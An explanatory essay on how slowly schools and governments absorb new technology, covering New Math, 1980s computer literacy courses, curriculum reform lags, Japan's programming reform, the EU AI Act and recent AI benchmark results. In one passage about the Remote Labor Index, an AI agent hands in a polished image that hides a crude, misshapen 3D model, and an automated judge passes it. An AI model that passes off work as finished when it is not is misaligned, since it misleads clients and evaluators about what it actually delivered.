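# Why public institutions absorb new technology slowly: New Math, 1980s computer literacy and the lessons for AI

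## What is a technology literacy campaign, and what does it mean to fall behind?

A literacy campaign is an organised effort, usually backed by government, to give a whole population a new basic skill. Older campaigns taught reading and writing, as in 1961, when Cuba sent about 100,000 young volunteers into the countryside to teach adults. A technology literacy campaign has the same form, but officials start it because they expect a new technology to change work or national power and want everyone to be ready. Schools do most of the teaching because no other institution reaches nearly every child. Two American campaigns, New Math and the computer literacy courses of the 1980s, have records long enough to trace what followed.

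New Math was a reform of school mathematics that began in the United States in the early 1950s, spread widely in the 1960s and lost public favour in the 1970s. Its leaders, many of them university mathematicians, wanted pupils to learn why the rules work as well as how to apply them. A child learning to work out 3 × 14 would also learn the distributive property, which guarantees that 3 × 14 equals 3 × 10 plus 3 × 4. Max Beberman started one of the earliest projects at the University of Illinois in 1951. The most influential organisation was the School Mathematics Study Group, led by Edward Begle. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency, paid for all of the group's work, according to the historian Christopher Phillips in TIME. Governments at every level and private foundations also paid to train working teachers.

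The computer literacy courses came a generation later, once microcomputers such as the Apple II were cheap enough for schools to buy. In 1983 *A Nation at Risk*, a federal commission's report, recommended that every high-school student take half a year of computer science. Pupils typically learned the parts of a computer and some programming in BASIC, a language for beginners. American states and districts bought most of the machines, with help from parents' groups and manufacturers who hoped for future customers. Britain ran a more centralised version. The BBC launched a Computer Literacy Project in 1982, with television programmes and its own microcomputer, and the government paid half the price of a machine for each secondary school.

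New Math did not teach students to use a device, but its promoters presented it as an answer to technical change. In 1961 the mathematician G. Baley Price attributed the reform to advances in mathematical research, to automation and to the digital computer, which could calculate faster than any group of people. Others pointed to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, and to the fear that the United States was losing a scientific race. In 1964 TIME wrote that mathematics was "vital in a day of computers, automation, games theory, quality control". The computer may not have been the largest part of the case for New Math, though. According to Phillips, the School Mathematics Study Group won its federal money with a conservative argument, that professional mathematicians should take the curriculum back from progressive educators.

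The two campaigns are useful to compare because they took nearly opposite approaches. The New Math reformers responded to the computer by teaching the structure of an old subject, mathematics, while the computer literacy courses had pupils use computers.

### Who decides what American pupils learn

The US Constitution does not mention education, so the states have the power to run schools, and they leave most daily decisions to local school districts. The country had about 40,000 districts in 1960, about 16,000 in 1980 and roughly 13,000 now. In most districts, an elected board hires the superintendent and approves the textbooks, and local property taxes supply a large share of the money. States set graduation requirements and license teachers. Since the 1990s they have also published standards, which list what pupils should know by the end of each grade.

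The United States has no national syllabus, and federal law bars the Department of Education from directing what schools teach. In France, a minister can change the syllabus for every public school by decree. The closest American equivalent is the Common Core, a set of standards in mathematics and English. State governors and school chiefs sponsored it in 2010, and each state could accept or refuse it. Even this voluntary scheme caused an uproar. Phillips cites a count of 25,000 news articles about it in 2013.

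Commercial publishers do much of what a national syllabus would do. They write the textbooks and sell them to districts, and in some states districts can spend state money only on books from an approved list. Large states with such lists, Texas above all, therefore influence what publishers print for everyone else. A federal agency can pay mathematicians to write a model textbook, as the National Science Foundation did, but it cannot make publishers imitate it, districts buy it or teachers teach from it. Any of them can decline or wait. Phillips, drawing on the education historians David Tyack and Larry Cuban, notes that most districts are also too poor to update their textbooks regularly.

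### What the book prescribes and what the teacher does

Because so many people can say no, a reform can be official and still change very little. The written curriculum, which standards and textbooks prescribe, can differ from the taught curriculum, which is what teachers do in class. The New Math reformers, for example, wanted cleaner mathematical language, so they discouraged words such as "borrowing" and "cancel" and wanted teachers to distinguish a numeral (the written sign) from a number (the quantity it stands for). A teacher could have the new textbook open and still tell children to borrow from the tens column. An official who only counted textbooks would record this as a successful reform, because the difference could be seen only by watching the class.

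The content of a campaign also divides into tool skills and durable knowledge. A tool skill is the ability to use a particular product or programming language. A pupil using an Apple II in 1983 needed to know that typing CATALOG listed the files on a disk, but hardly anyone needs to know that now. Durable knowledge stays useful when the tools change. Someone who can estimate an answer will notice when a result is ten times too large, whether it comes from a pocket calculator or a chatbot.

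Many lessons teach both. A pupil who wrote a loop in BASIC learned the keywords FOR and NEXT, which belong to that language, and the idea of repeating an instruction a set number of times, which applies to programming in general. That idea may or may not help the pupil in another language, or with a problem that involves no computer. Psychologists call it transfer when something learned in one setting helps a person do better in another. Advocates of technology courses have often taken transfer for granted, and much of their case depends on it, because without transfer a programming course is worth only as much as the language it teaches.

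### Late, on paper, or out of date

The complaint that schools have "fallen behind" covers several different failures, and they call for different remedies.

The most familiar way to fall behind is to be late. The adoption lag is the time between a technology or idea becoming available and an institution using it in earnest. A district that buys six computers and locks them in a cupboard has not adopted them. Delay can build up at many stages, from the first official report to the last teacher's training.

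An institution can also adopt a change only on paper. The state publishes a standard and the district buys the textbooks, but lessons go on as before. This failure is harder to detect than late adoption because the usual records (laws passed, machines bought, teachers enrolled in a workshop) show progress. Only observing lessons or testing pupils will reveal it.

A school can also fall behind when it promptly teaches the skill people asked for, if that skill is already out of date or will be before pupils can use it. One way to think about this is the skill's half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value in use. Suppose a skill has a half-life of three years, and a school teaches it to fourteen-year-olds as soon as it appears. By the time a pupil starts work at eighteen, the skill has about 40% of its original value. If the school took five years to set up the course, the figure drops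 to about 12%. Real skills don't lose value so smoothly, but the example illustrates why a delay that does little harm in arithmetic can ruin a course on a particular computer program.

Speed alone is therefore a poor goal. A state can cut its adoption lag by buying a course on this year's leading chatbot, but the skills its pupils learn may soon be out of date. Haste also leaves less time to test a course or train teachers, which gives critics something to complain about and can contribute to a backlash (organised public or professional opposition that reverses or restricts a reform). Late adopters sometimes do better. For example, a school that never taught the Apple II's disk commands lost very little.

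However, waiting can harm pupils when the knowledge is durable and the change is large, because those who leave school without it may never get another organised chance to learn it. It is hard to tell early on whether a new technology requires durable knowledge or knowledge that will soon be out of date, especially when the technology is changing quickly.

### How fast AI is moving

Many governments and companies now call for AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and judgement people are said to need to use AI well and to decide when not to use it. Definitions differ, and AI keeps changing while people write them. The scores and dates from two tests give a sense of how fast it is changing.

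ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions. Players must work out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning, then win in as few moves as possible. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which built the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. The leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By late July the best score in the foundation's published results table was 30.16%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95% on 2 September, and its successor GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November.

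The scores near 100% depend on how the test is set up. ARC Prize runs it in two ways, which it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself during the game. The adapted setup uses memory features designed by the model's maker, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and 100% in the adapted one, as Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026*.

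The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike, but a pupil or an office worker will usually use a model inside its maker's own product, with the memory features switched on. Even on the stricter measure, the figure rose from under 1% to 70% in eight months, less than a school year.

Before the launch, the test's designers guessed that AI would remain less efficient than people. It might finish a game, but only after using far more actions than a person needs. That guess proved wrong within half a year. In September, GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. Anyone writing a lesson on what AI cannot do has to make a similar prediction with less information, and the lesson will take longer to reach a classroom.

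ARC Prize acknowledges that games with fixed rules are a narrow sample of life, so it helps to look at paid work too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects freelance projects that paid professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's and record how often the AI's is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in 2026, and both figures appear in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.1, about ten weeks older, had scored 17.9%.

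Better models do not account for the whole rise. For its 2026 tests the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents better software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Even at 41.3%, most projects still fall short of the professional's version, and it is hard to guess which ones will. At least up to Fable 5, the agents' success rate was no lower on projects that take people longer. The models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet failed at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A rule such as "give the AI the short jobs" would have misled pupils.

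One of the projects suggests what might be worth teaching instead. A client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. The automated judge that the Center had built to replace human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. The Center attributes the gap to AI agents still operating professional design software badly. To catch the fake, someone had to open the 3D file, look at the geometry and know what a sound model of a bathroom looks like. People learn that by studying design, and it would be just as useful for checking a picture from next year's model.

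## Why do schools and governments take so long to absorb new technology?

If a state decided today that every pupil should learn to check an AI's work closely, it would have to review its standards, buy textbooks and train teachers, each on a separate calendar. A good part of the delay in adopting new technology is time spent waiting for the next date on one of those calendars.

The OECD's *What Students Learn Matters* (2020) splits the delay into four parts. Recognition lag is the time before anyone in authority sees that the curriculum needs to change. Decision lag is the time they then take to agree on a plan. Implementation lag is the time the plan takes to change lessons, and impact lag is the time before the effect on pupils becomes visible.

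### Noticing and deciding

Officials notice late partly because they cannot tell which changes will last. The OECD illustrates the difficulty with a World Economic Forum figure that 65% of children entering primary school will work in jobs that do not yet exist. The Forum had presented it only as a popular estimate, and journalists who looked for a study behind it found none. Even if the figure were right, a curriculum authority could not use it to decide what to teach. Recognition lag is also the hardest stage to measure, because nobody records when a need arises.

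Even when the need for a change is clear, it often has to wait for the next scheduled curriculum reform. Of 33 countries and jurisdictions that answered the OECD's questionnaire, 13 carry out major curriculum reforms every five to ten years, 3 do so more often, and 2 do so every fifteen to twenty years. The other 15 revise their curriculum when they see a need, or continuously.

Fixed cycles cause delay even when everyone keeps to schedule. A state might review its standards every eight years, while its districts replace textbooks every six years and set a training budget every year. A need that could arise at any time would wait, on average, half a cycle at each stage: four years for the review, three for the textbooks and six months for the budget. The total is seven and a half years, not counting time for writing, printing or teaching. This assumes that the three calendars are unrelated.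 If districts bought textbooks soon after each review, most of the three-year wait would disappear. The OECD also expects reforms to go faster when governments align exams, teacher certification and curriculum.

Adding a topic between curriculum reviews is usually quicker and cheaper than waiting for the next review. But every interest group has a topic to propose, and the timetable fills up if countries add topics without removing any. Consultation also takes time. Research is split on whether a national ministry decides faster than thousands of local boards. Some studies found centralised systems quicker because they have fewer people to persuade, while others found that small local reforms moved faster and more smoothly than national ones.

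An essay in Education Week (1995) compared the speeds at which the media, politicians, bureaucracies and teachers work to clocks. By the time the bureaucratic clock has moved one hour, the media's and elected politicians' clocks have often gone all the way round. The teachers' clock is slower still. A politician can announce a policy in an election season, but someone then has to turn it into procedures that a head teacher can follow. The essay did not blame the delay on lazy administrators. Its examples include state rules on computer literacy, which spread quickly in the 1980s.

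### From the plan to the lesson

Most of the delay comes after the decision. The curriculum researcher Jan van den Akker reviewed 11 jurisdictions and found that a full national reform took about two years to decide and eight to implement, according to the OECD. Pupils first used a new curriculum two to eight years after its official announcement, with an average of six. In the OECD's own data from 25 countries and jurisdictions, reforms of secondary education took an average of 9.5 years.

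These averages are rough. The countries supplied the dates, several of them reported only one reform, and the OECD could measure a reform only if it had a clear start and end. Because phases overlap, the OECD warns against comparing their lengths across countries. The count also starts with official planning, which leaves out the years before anyone noticed the problem.

Much of the delay comes from the time it takes to train teachers. They have to learn new material and drop habits that used to work, usually while teaching a full timetable. In the OECD's 2018 survey of teachers, 41% said that keeping up with changing official requirements caused them "quite a bit" or "a lot" of stress. When training is scarce, as it was for New Math, a teacher may support a reform and still be unable to teach it.

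Exams also hold the old curriculum in place, because examiners cannot fairly test a new topic until a whole year group has taken the full course, which can take three or four years. Until then, teachers have little reason to spend lessons on it. After passing the initial policy, the Czech Republic spent 14 years debating and trying out versions of a new school-leaving exam. Parents often prefer the exam they know. The OECD's *How Seaworthy is Your Curriculum Reform?* lists their worry about grades and future prospects among the reasons reforms stall, along with untrained teachers and old textbooks.

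Hungary and Northern Ireland began changing lessons while they were still planning and deciding on their secondary reforms, which took between one and seven years. Quebec mostly finished one phase before starting the next and took 24 years to reform lower secondary education. The comparison doesn't prove that overlapping phases saves time, since it is easier to do in small reforms.

### Waiting for results

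The effects of a complete curriculum redesign may take more than 15 years to identify. Narrow reforms show results sooner. Chile, Latvia and Hong Kong raised their international scores in literacy and numeracy within six years. Proof can take much longer. Wolfe notes in *Can't Get There From Here* that AVID, an American programme that prepares pupils for college, began in 1980 and met a federal standard of evidence for its effects in 2020.

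Politicians rarely wait long enough to see a reform's effects. In 1998 Japan's education ministry cut teaching hours and content to make room for project work across subjects. Schools began using the new standards in 2002. In 2003, Japanese 15-year-olds did worse than expected in reading on PISA, the OECD's international test. Critics blamed the reform, and in 2008 the ministry raised the hours and content again. But the pupils who sat the 2003 test had spent little more than a year under the new standards, after eight years under the old ones. The ministry's advisers did find real faults in the reform, such as cuts that left subjects inconsistent, but the PISA score was weak evidence for any of them.

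### Japan's programming lessons, 2013 to 2025

Japan's next big reform, which made programming compulsory, took nearly five years to go from proposal to published standards. The government called for programming in schools in its growth strategy of June 2013. In November 2014 the education minister asked an advisory body, the Central Council for Education, to consider a new curriculum, and the council reported in December 2016. The ministry published the standards for primary and lower secondary schools in March 2017, and those for upper secondary schools a year later.

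Teaching began in primary schools in April 2020, lower secondary schools in April 2021 and upper secondary schools in April 2022, where it started with the youngest year group. Those pupils took Informatics I, a compulsory course that includes programming. In January 2025 they sat the first national university entrance test to include an informatics paper.

For upper secondary pupils, officials took about a year and a half to move from the idea to a formal request, and over three more years to agree the standards. Schools and publishers then had four years to prepare, and another two years and nine months passed before the exam. The whole process took eleven years and seven months, even though the country had a national curriculum and the ministry kept to its timetable.

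ChatGPT came out in November 2022, seven months after the first Informatics I lessons. In December 2024, a month before pupils first sat the informatics exam, the minister asked the council to start on the next curriculum, so the ministry began its revision without knowing how the course had gone.

### How long technologies took to spread

Paul Mort, of Teachers College at Columbia University, and Francis Cornell made the classic estimate for schools in 1941. They estimated that a practice such as the kindergarten took about 50 years to spread completely, and found that more than 15 years passed before 3% of schools had adopted it. McClelland (1968) repeated the figures in *The Process of Effecting Change*, a talk to military psychologists, taking them from a book by the sociologist Everett Rogers.

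New practices usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If "complete" means 97% of schools, a symmetrical curve through Mort's two points reaches about 8% of schools after 20 years and half after about 32. At 20 years, an observer could easily have mistaken the practice for a failed experiment.

Mort's numbers are old, and the kindergarten is an expensive example, since each class needs a room and a teacher. Matthew Miles, who studied innovation in education, thought that new practices spread much faster in the 1960s than in the 1930s. Outside schools, McClelland reported that farmers took about 15 years to adopt a new hybrid corn and doctors took about two years to adopt a new drug. Part of the difference is what Rogers called divisibility, meaning that people can try an innovation on a small scale. A doctor can prescribe a drug to one patient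 and a farmer can plant one field, but a school can't easily open a small part of a kindergarten.

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn tried to measure the lag for whole countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), they estimated that countries had adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Their sample covered 166 countries over two centuries. The figure comes from a model, and their 2008 draft put it at 47 years.

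There is no record of when a country adopted the telephone in earnest, so the economists infer the date from how much people use the technology. In later versions of the method, the logarithm of use depends on ln(T − D), where T is the number of years since the invention and D is the adoption lag, the number of years between invention and adoption. That curve is steep at first and then flattens. If use of the same invention is climbing more steeply in one country than in another, the economists infer that the first country adopted it later. If the two curves have the same shape but one is lower, they infer that both countries started at the same time and that one uses the technology less.

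Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. They found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 for those invented after 2000. Some of that fall may be an artefact, since nobody can yet observe a 40-year lag for a technology invented in 2005. The data also cover only technologies that caught on, so they can't show how often a country gained by ignoring one that failed. Developing countries now adopt technologies sooner, but they use them only about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. Early adoption followed by light use is also common in schools, where the written curriculum often changes before teachers change what they teach.

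### The European Union's AI law

The EU's AI Act shows the same stages. It bans a few uses of AI, sets obligations for companies that make general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots) and regulates "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants or marking exams.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
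| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position, with duties for the models behind chatbots |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and the national governments reach a deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans begin to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models begin |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk duties |
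| 27 July 2026 | The postponement enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for high-risk uses such as exam marking |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for high-risk AI inside products that EU safety law already covers |

The postponement, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, came six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Exam-marking software will now come under the rules more than six and a half years after they were proposed. Lawmakers took about half of that time. Much of the rest was spent waiting for detailed technical standards, the Act's equivalent of textbooks. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline. The Commission then argued that companies could not reasonably comply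 with rules whose details did not yet exist. Digital-rights groups saw the postponement as a concession to industry.

The rules for chatbots came much faster. The 2021 proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models, but such duties applied two years and eight months after ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers could add them quickly because they were already negotiating a bill, much as a ministry can add a topic to a curriculum it is already revising.

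How quickly the EU AI Act goes out of date also depends partly on how it defines what it regulates. Its high-risk list names uses, such as marking exams, rather than particular kinds of software, so a list drawn up largely in 2021 still makes sense. For general-purpose models, the Act presumes "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Lawmakers chose that threshold in 2023 and let the Commission change it because they expected it to become outdated.

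### AI in government departments

Governments are also slow to use AI themselves. The UK's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies in autumn 2023 and published the results in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (March 2024). Of the 87 that answered, 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes, and 70% said a lack of skills was a barrier.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (July 2025) that eleven agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. Officials told the auditors that they struggled to comply with existing federal rules, to find the money and technical resources, and to keep their own policies on acceptable use up to date.

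The American count measures adoption better than it measures use. Agencies compile the lists themselves, and a small pilot counts the same as a system with thousands of daily users. The figures in both audits also go out of date quickly. The British audit appeared about five months after its survey, and the American one described the previous year's inventories.

### Do slow schools filter out fads?

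There is a reasonable case for adopting technology slowly. Schools spend public money on children who cannot opt out of the lessons, and a careful school will avoid many new ideas that fail. Twentieth-century American classrooms are a good test of this argument because reformers repeatedly promised to transform them with machines.

New classroom technologies have often come with large promises. Thomas Edison predicted in 1913 that film would replace textbooks within ten years, as the MIT education researcher Justin Reich recalled on the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026). Radio's promoters claimed that it would turn a poor school into a privileged one. In 2009, by Reich's account, the business scholar Clayton Christensen expected half of secondary school courses to be online by 2019, at a third of the cost. In *Teachers and Machines*,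 Cuban (1986) called the lecture, film, radio, television and the microcomputer "first cousins" and traced such forecasts to an old dream of productivity, in which pupils take in more while teachers do the same work or less.

Teachers mostly went on as before. Equipment was part of the problem. Cuban recalls that a whole high school social studies department might share one film projector and have few films to show on it. But he thinks that how schools organise teaching and what teachers believe about their lessons matter more. He told Education Week's *Classroom Technology* (1999) that the machines that did well were flexible and added to what teachers already did. The mimeograph, a cheap duplicating machine, let teachers hand out worksheets and copied passages without changing the timetable.

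The machines ran into what Cuban and his fellow historian David Tyack called the "grammar of schooling". The phrase, which Tyack and William Tobin introduced in 1994, means the forms of organisation and teaching that persist through one reform after another, such as age-graded classes, separate subjects and one teacher to a room. Reformers have tried schools without grades, flexible periods, merged subjects and team teaching, but most of these experiments did not last long, according to NCEE's *The Grammar of Schooling*. Teachers also co-opt reforms they don't want, comply as little as possible or resist outright, as Tyack and Cuban describe in passages reprinted in Education Next's *What We’ve Forgotten About School Reform*. Even successful reforms lose some of their parts. Early kindergarten teachers, for example, visited families at home, but this service soon disappeared once public schools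 took over.

The idea of a "grammar of schooling" explains why schools stay the same better than it explains why they change. Cohen and Mehta (2017), in *Why Reform Sometimes Succeeds*, found that lasting reforms solved problems people already knew they had, came with usable materials and guidance, and fitted the values of teachers and parents. Courtney and Mann (2020), in *Thinking with ‘lexical’ features to reconceptualize the ‘grammar’ of schooling*, move the focus from the school to the society around it. On that view, retraining teachers will not be enough if parents and employers still expect the familiar kind of school.

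The case for adopting technology slowly holds up fairly well for film, radio and television. A district that ignored Edison and kept its textbooks lost little. *Media in the Classroom*, an alternative history of these technologies, weakens the case somewhat by attributing much of their failure to poor educational content, a neglected factor, rather than to the technology. If so, teachers were right to reject the films they had, but nobody learned what good ones might have done.

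The bigger problem is that schools did not choose new tools and practices for their effect on learning. They adopted the mimeograph because it suited the lessons teachers already gave, and nobody had to show that more worksheets taught children more. The same preference for the familiar kept kindergarten out of most schools for decades, and the children who missed it could not attend later. Slow adoption delays good ideas as well as bad ones, and Mort's curve suggests that the two can look alike for 20 years. It also does not stop every fad, since schools still rushed to require computer literacy.

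The filter also works only when the school is the buyer. A district could decline to buy projectors, but pupils can open a chatbot at home whatever their school's policy. One high school teacher in Chicago now has pupils do more of their written work in class, on paper. For the essays they still write at home, he and his colleagues use their own money to buy software that replays how each document was typed. Some pupils get round it by asking ChatGPT for the essay and retyping it at a believable speed.

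## How did New Math spread, and how much of it reached the classroom?

School districts could have declined New Math, but in the early 1960s few wanted to. *Change in Mathematics Education Since the Late 1950's* (Fey, 1978) describes it as a fad that every school felt obliged to join. The reform was about ten years old by the early 1960s, and most of the work had gone into high school courses.

### Illinois, Sputnik and Yale

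Max Beberman's University of Illinois Committee on School Mathematics, which began in 1951, wrote courses only for grades 9 to 12. It favoured discovery teaching, in which pupils work out general rules for themselves from examples. In *The Development of Secondary School Mathematics Education in the United States, 1950-1965*, Nee (1990) traces this method to progressive educators such as Francis Parker, who in the 1870s replaced rote arithmetic in Quincy, Massachusetts, with lessons about real objects. New Math therefore took part of its teaching method from the progressive movement, although its mathematicians later promised to end that movement's hold on the curriculum.

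Sputnik brought far more money to a reform that had already begun. In January 1958, three months after the launch, President Eisenhower asked Congress to expand the training of science and mathematics teachers. Congress gave the National Science Foundation more than $134 million for the year beginning that July, according to Howell (2016) in *That Much-Maligned Monster*, a history of teacher training for New Math.

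In March 1958 a conference of mathematicians set up the School Mathematics Study Group at Yale, with the backing of the two main mathematical societies and the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics. Edward Begle, a Yale topologist, gave up his research to run the group and later moved it to Stanford. According to press reports in 1974, its funding totaled $10 million to $12 million.

The College Board, which runs college entrance exams, had appointed its own Commission on Mathematics in 1955. The commission's 1959 report set out a detailed programme for pupils heading to college, and most of it reorganised topics that high schools already taught. Schools would combine plane and solid geometry in one course, merge trigonometry with advanced algebra, and teach inequalities alongside equations. Ideas such as set and function would appear in every course and unify the subject. The commission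 also wanted some logic, modern algebra, probability and statistics.

The reform came to elementary schools last. In *The Process of Education* (1960), the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued for teaching the underlying structure of a subject, which gave reformers a psychological case for what they already wanted to do. Begle's group later wrote books for every grade from kindergarten up. Many of the people who wrote early elementary courses assumed that young children could learn far more than schools had ever asked of them, an assumption Fey calls naive optimism.

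The money lasted about a decade. President Nixon's first budget, in 1969, left out the teacher institutes. Congress restored them briefly, according to the mathematician Ralph Raimi's *Brief Chronology and Dramatis Personae of The New Math* in the Nonpartisan Education Review. Begle's group closed in 1972.

### Free textbooks for publishers to copy

Begle started with textbooks because commercial publishers had little reason to change them. In the Nonpartisan Education Review's *Whatever Happened to the New Math?*, Raimi says the typical textbook author was the head of a school science department in a district large enough to make the book profitable. Publishers avoided new material because no school would buy it. Raimi sides with the mathematicians and has little patience for colleges of education, so his account of the old books is harsh. Fey, more neutrally, says that committees recommended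 a syllabus and independent authors turned it into books for the market.

The School Mathematics Study Group used teams instead of single authors to write its textbooks. Mathematicians led the teams and worked with practising teachers to plan a syllabus and write a draft. Teachers then tried the draft in their own classes and sent back reports. The next summer the writers met again and used the reports to revise the pupils' book and the teacher's guide for another round of trials. Begle included teachers to keep the books within reach of a real class, but Raimi thinks the books were still too hard.

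The School Mathematics Study Group put its finished books in the public domain as models for publishers and invited companies to copy them freely. It also sold thousands of cheaply duplicated copies. Its project entry, *School Mathematics Study Group (SMSG)*, lists nearly 290 items, including teacher's guides, Spanish translations and a *Very Short Course in Mathematics for Parents*. One course, *Algorithms, Computation and Mathematics*, had separate companion volumes for the programming languages FORTRAN and ALGOL, so a school could switch languages and keep the main text.

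Free copying spread the books quickly, but it left the group with no control over what publishers kept. Many publishers advertised their textbooks as New Math after changing very little. Fey describes books that opened with a chapter on sets (collections of things, such as the even numbers) and never used the idea again.

The order in which the group wrote its books was partly to blame. It wrote the high school books first and began them with sets, because pupils had never met the idea. It then added sets to the elementary books, planning to build on them when it revised the high school series. The group closed before making that revision, so every year's book still opened with a chapter on sets. Commercial publishers copied the repetition.

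### A subtraction in base eight

Tom Lehrer, a mathematician and songwriter, set one of the new exercises to music in his 1965 song *New Math*: 342 minus 173.

Under the old method, a pupil subtracting 173 from 342 "borrowed" a one, wrote it beside the 2 and carried on. The reformers wanted pupils to know that this one stood for ten ones. The number 342 is 3 hundreds, 4 tens and 2 ones. The pupil can't take 3 ones from 2 ones, so she exchanges a ten for ten ones. She now has 3 tens and 12 ones, and 12 − 3 leaves 9 ones. She can't take 7 tens from 3 tens either, so she exchanges a hundred for ten tens. She now has 13 tens, and 13 − 7 leaves 6 tens. Finally, 2 hundreds minus 1 hundred leaves 1 hundred, so the answer is 169.

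The teacher might then ask for the same subtraction in base eight, where the columns are ones, eights and sixty-fours. The pupil exchanges one eight for eight ones, which gives her 10 ones, and 10 − 3 leaves 7. She has 3 eights left and needs to take away 7, so she exchanges one sixty-four for eight eights. That gives her 11 eights, and 11 − 7 leaves 4. In the sixty-fours column, 2 − 1 leaves 1, so she writes 147.

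Converting to base ten confirms this. In base eight, 342 means 3 × 64 + 4 × 8 + 2, or 226, and 173 means 1 × 64 + 7 × 8 + 3, or 123. The difference is 103, which equals 1 × 64 + 4 × 8 + 7, or 147 in base eight.

Subtraction in base eight was meant to make pupils think about the exchange, since few would ever need the skill itself. In base ten, a child who has memorised the steps gets 169 whether or not she knows why they work, and the teacher can't tell from the answer. In base eight, adding ten out of habit produces a 9 in the last column, which must be wrong because base eight uses only the digits 0 to 7. To get the right answer, the child has to know that the size of the exchange depends on the base. Reformers expected this understanding to transfer to ordinary arithmetic.

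Most parents had learned the steps of arithmetic but not the reasons for them, so what they knew misled them. A father checking 342 − 173 in base eight as if it were ordinary arithmetic would get 169 and mark the correct answer, 147, wrong. If he then added 147 to 173, he would get 320 instead of 342, which would seem to confirm the mistake. If he tried to explain borrowing, he would be using a word that the teacher discouraged. According to Fey, the developers told parents not to be alarmed by the new vocabulary and said that one aim was for children to work more independently. Schools held meetings for parents, but these often presented a few of the strangest topics and left out most of the reasoning behind them.

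Older pupils encountered more proofs. They might start from a short list of rules for numbers, such as the distributive property, and derive facts they had always taken on trust. For example, since 0 = 0 + 0, the distributive property gives a × 0 = a × 0 + a × 0. Subtracting a × 0 from both sides leaves 0 = a × 0, so any number times zero is zero.

### Who went to the institutes

Teachers needed some mathematics to teach New Math well. Raimi describes a textbook lesson that showed what a subset was by having the boys in the class stand up, and then the girls. He had heard of a teacher who asked "the set of boys" to stand. A set is a mathematical object and can't stand up, so a teacher who confuses it with its members is teaching the word without the idea.

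Elementary teachers had the most to learn. In 1960, 29 states required no mathematics for an elementary teaching certificate, according to Howell. In the late 1950s, Elbert Fulkerson of Southern Illinois University gave 158 trainee elementary teachers 40 basic arithmetic problems, and they averaged 50%. One problem was to find the cost of a load of coal at $8.60 a ton, given that the truck weighed 12,550 pounds loaded and 5,100 pounds empty. Of the 158 trainees, 111 got it wrong.

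The National Science Foundation paid colleges to run institutes that retrained working teachers. Summer institutes for high school teachers began in 1954 and usually lasted six to eight weeks. Year-long institutes offered full-time study, and in-service institutes met after school or at weekends. In 1962 the summer programme had room for about 20,500 high school teachers and 2,000 college teachers at a cost of $26.4 million, and it covered teachers' fees and paid them up to $75 a week, according to Physics Today's *Summer Institutes* (1962). Zant of Oklahoma State University reported that almost 8,000 teachers would have completed a year-long institute by the summer of 1963. These figures cover all the sciences.

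Raimi says almost half of the country's high school mathematics teachers attended at least one institute. He gives no source, but a rough calculation makes the figure plausible. Newsweek put the number of these teachers at 135,000 in 1965. In 1961, 88 of the 395 summer institutes taught only mathematics, and about 140 taught several subjects, according to Physics Today's *Summer Institutes* (1961). If a third of the 20,500 places went to mathematics, ten summers at that rate would have covered about 68,000 teachers, or half. This estimate leaves out repeat visits, which would lower it, and the part-time institutes, which would raise it.

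The foundation did fund institutes for elementary teachers, although later accounts disagree about this. In 1962 it paid $711,500 for 21 summer institutes for 700 elementary teachers, supervisors and principals, according to a notice from the time, *Summer institutes in mathematics and mathematics-science*. Howell, drawing on a 1968 government history, counts 531 elementary institutes between 1959 and 1967, with 22,045 attendances. Fey was therefore wrong to write that the foundation's programmes were "specifically prohibited" from serving elementary teachers. Raimi recalls a few elementary institutes, mainly for experimentation.

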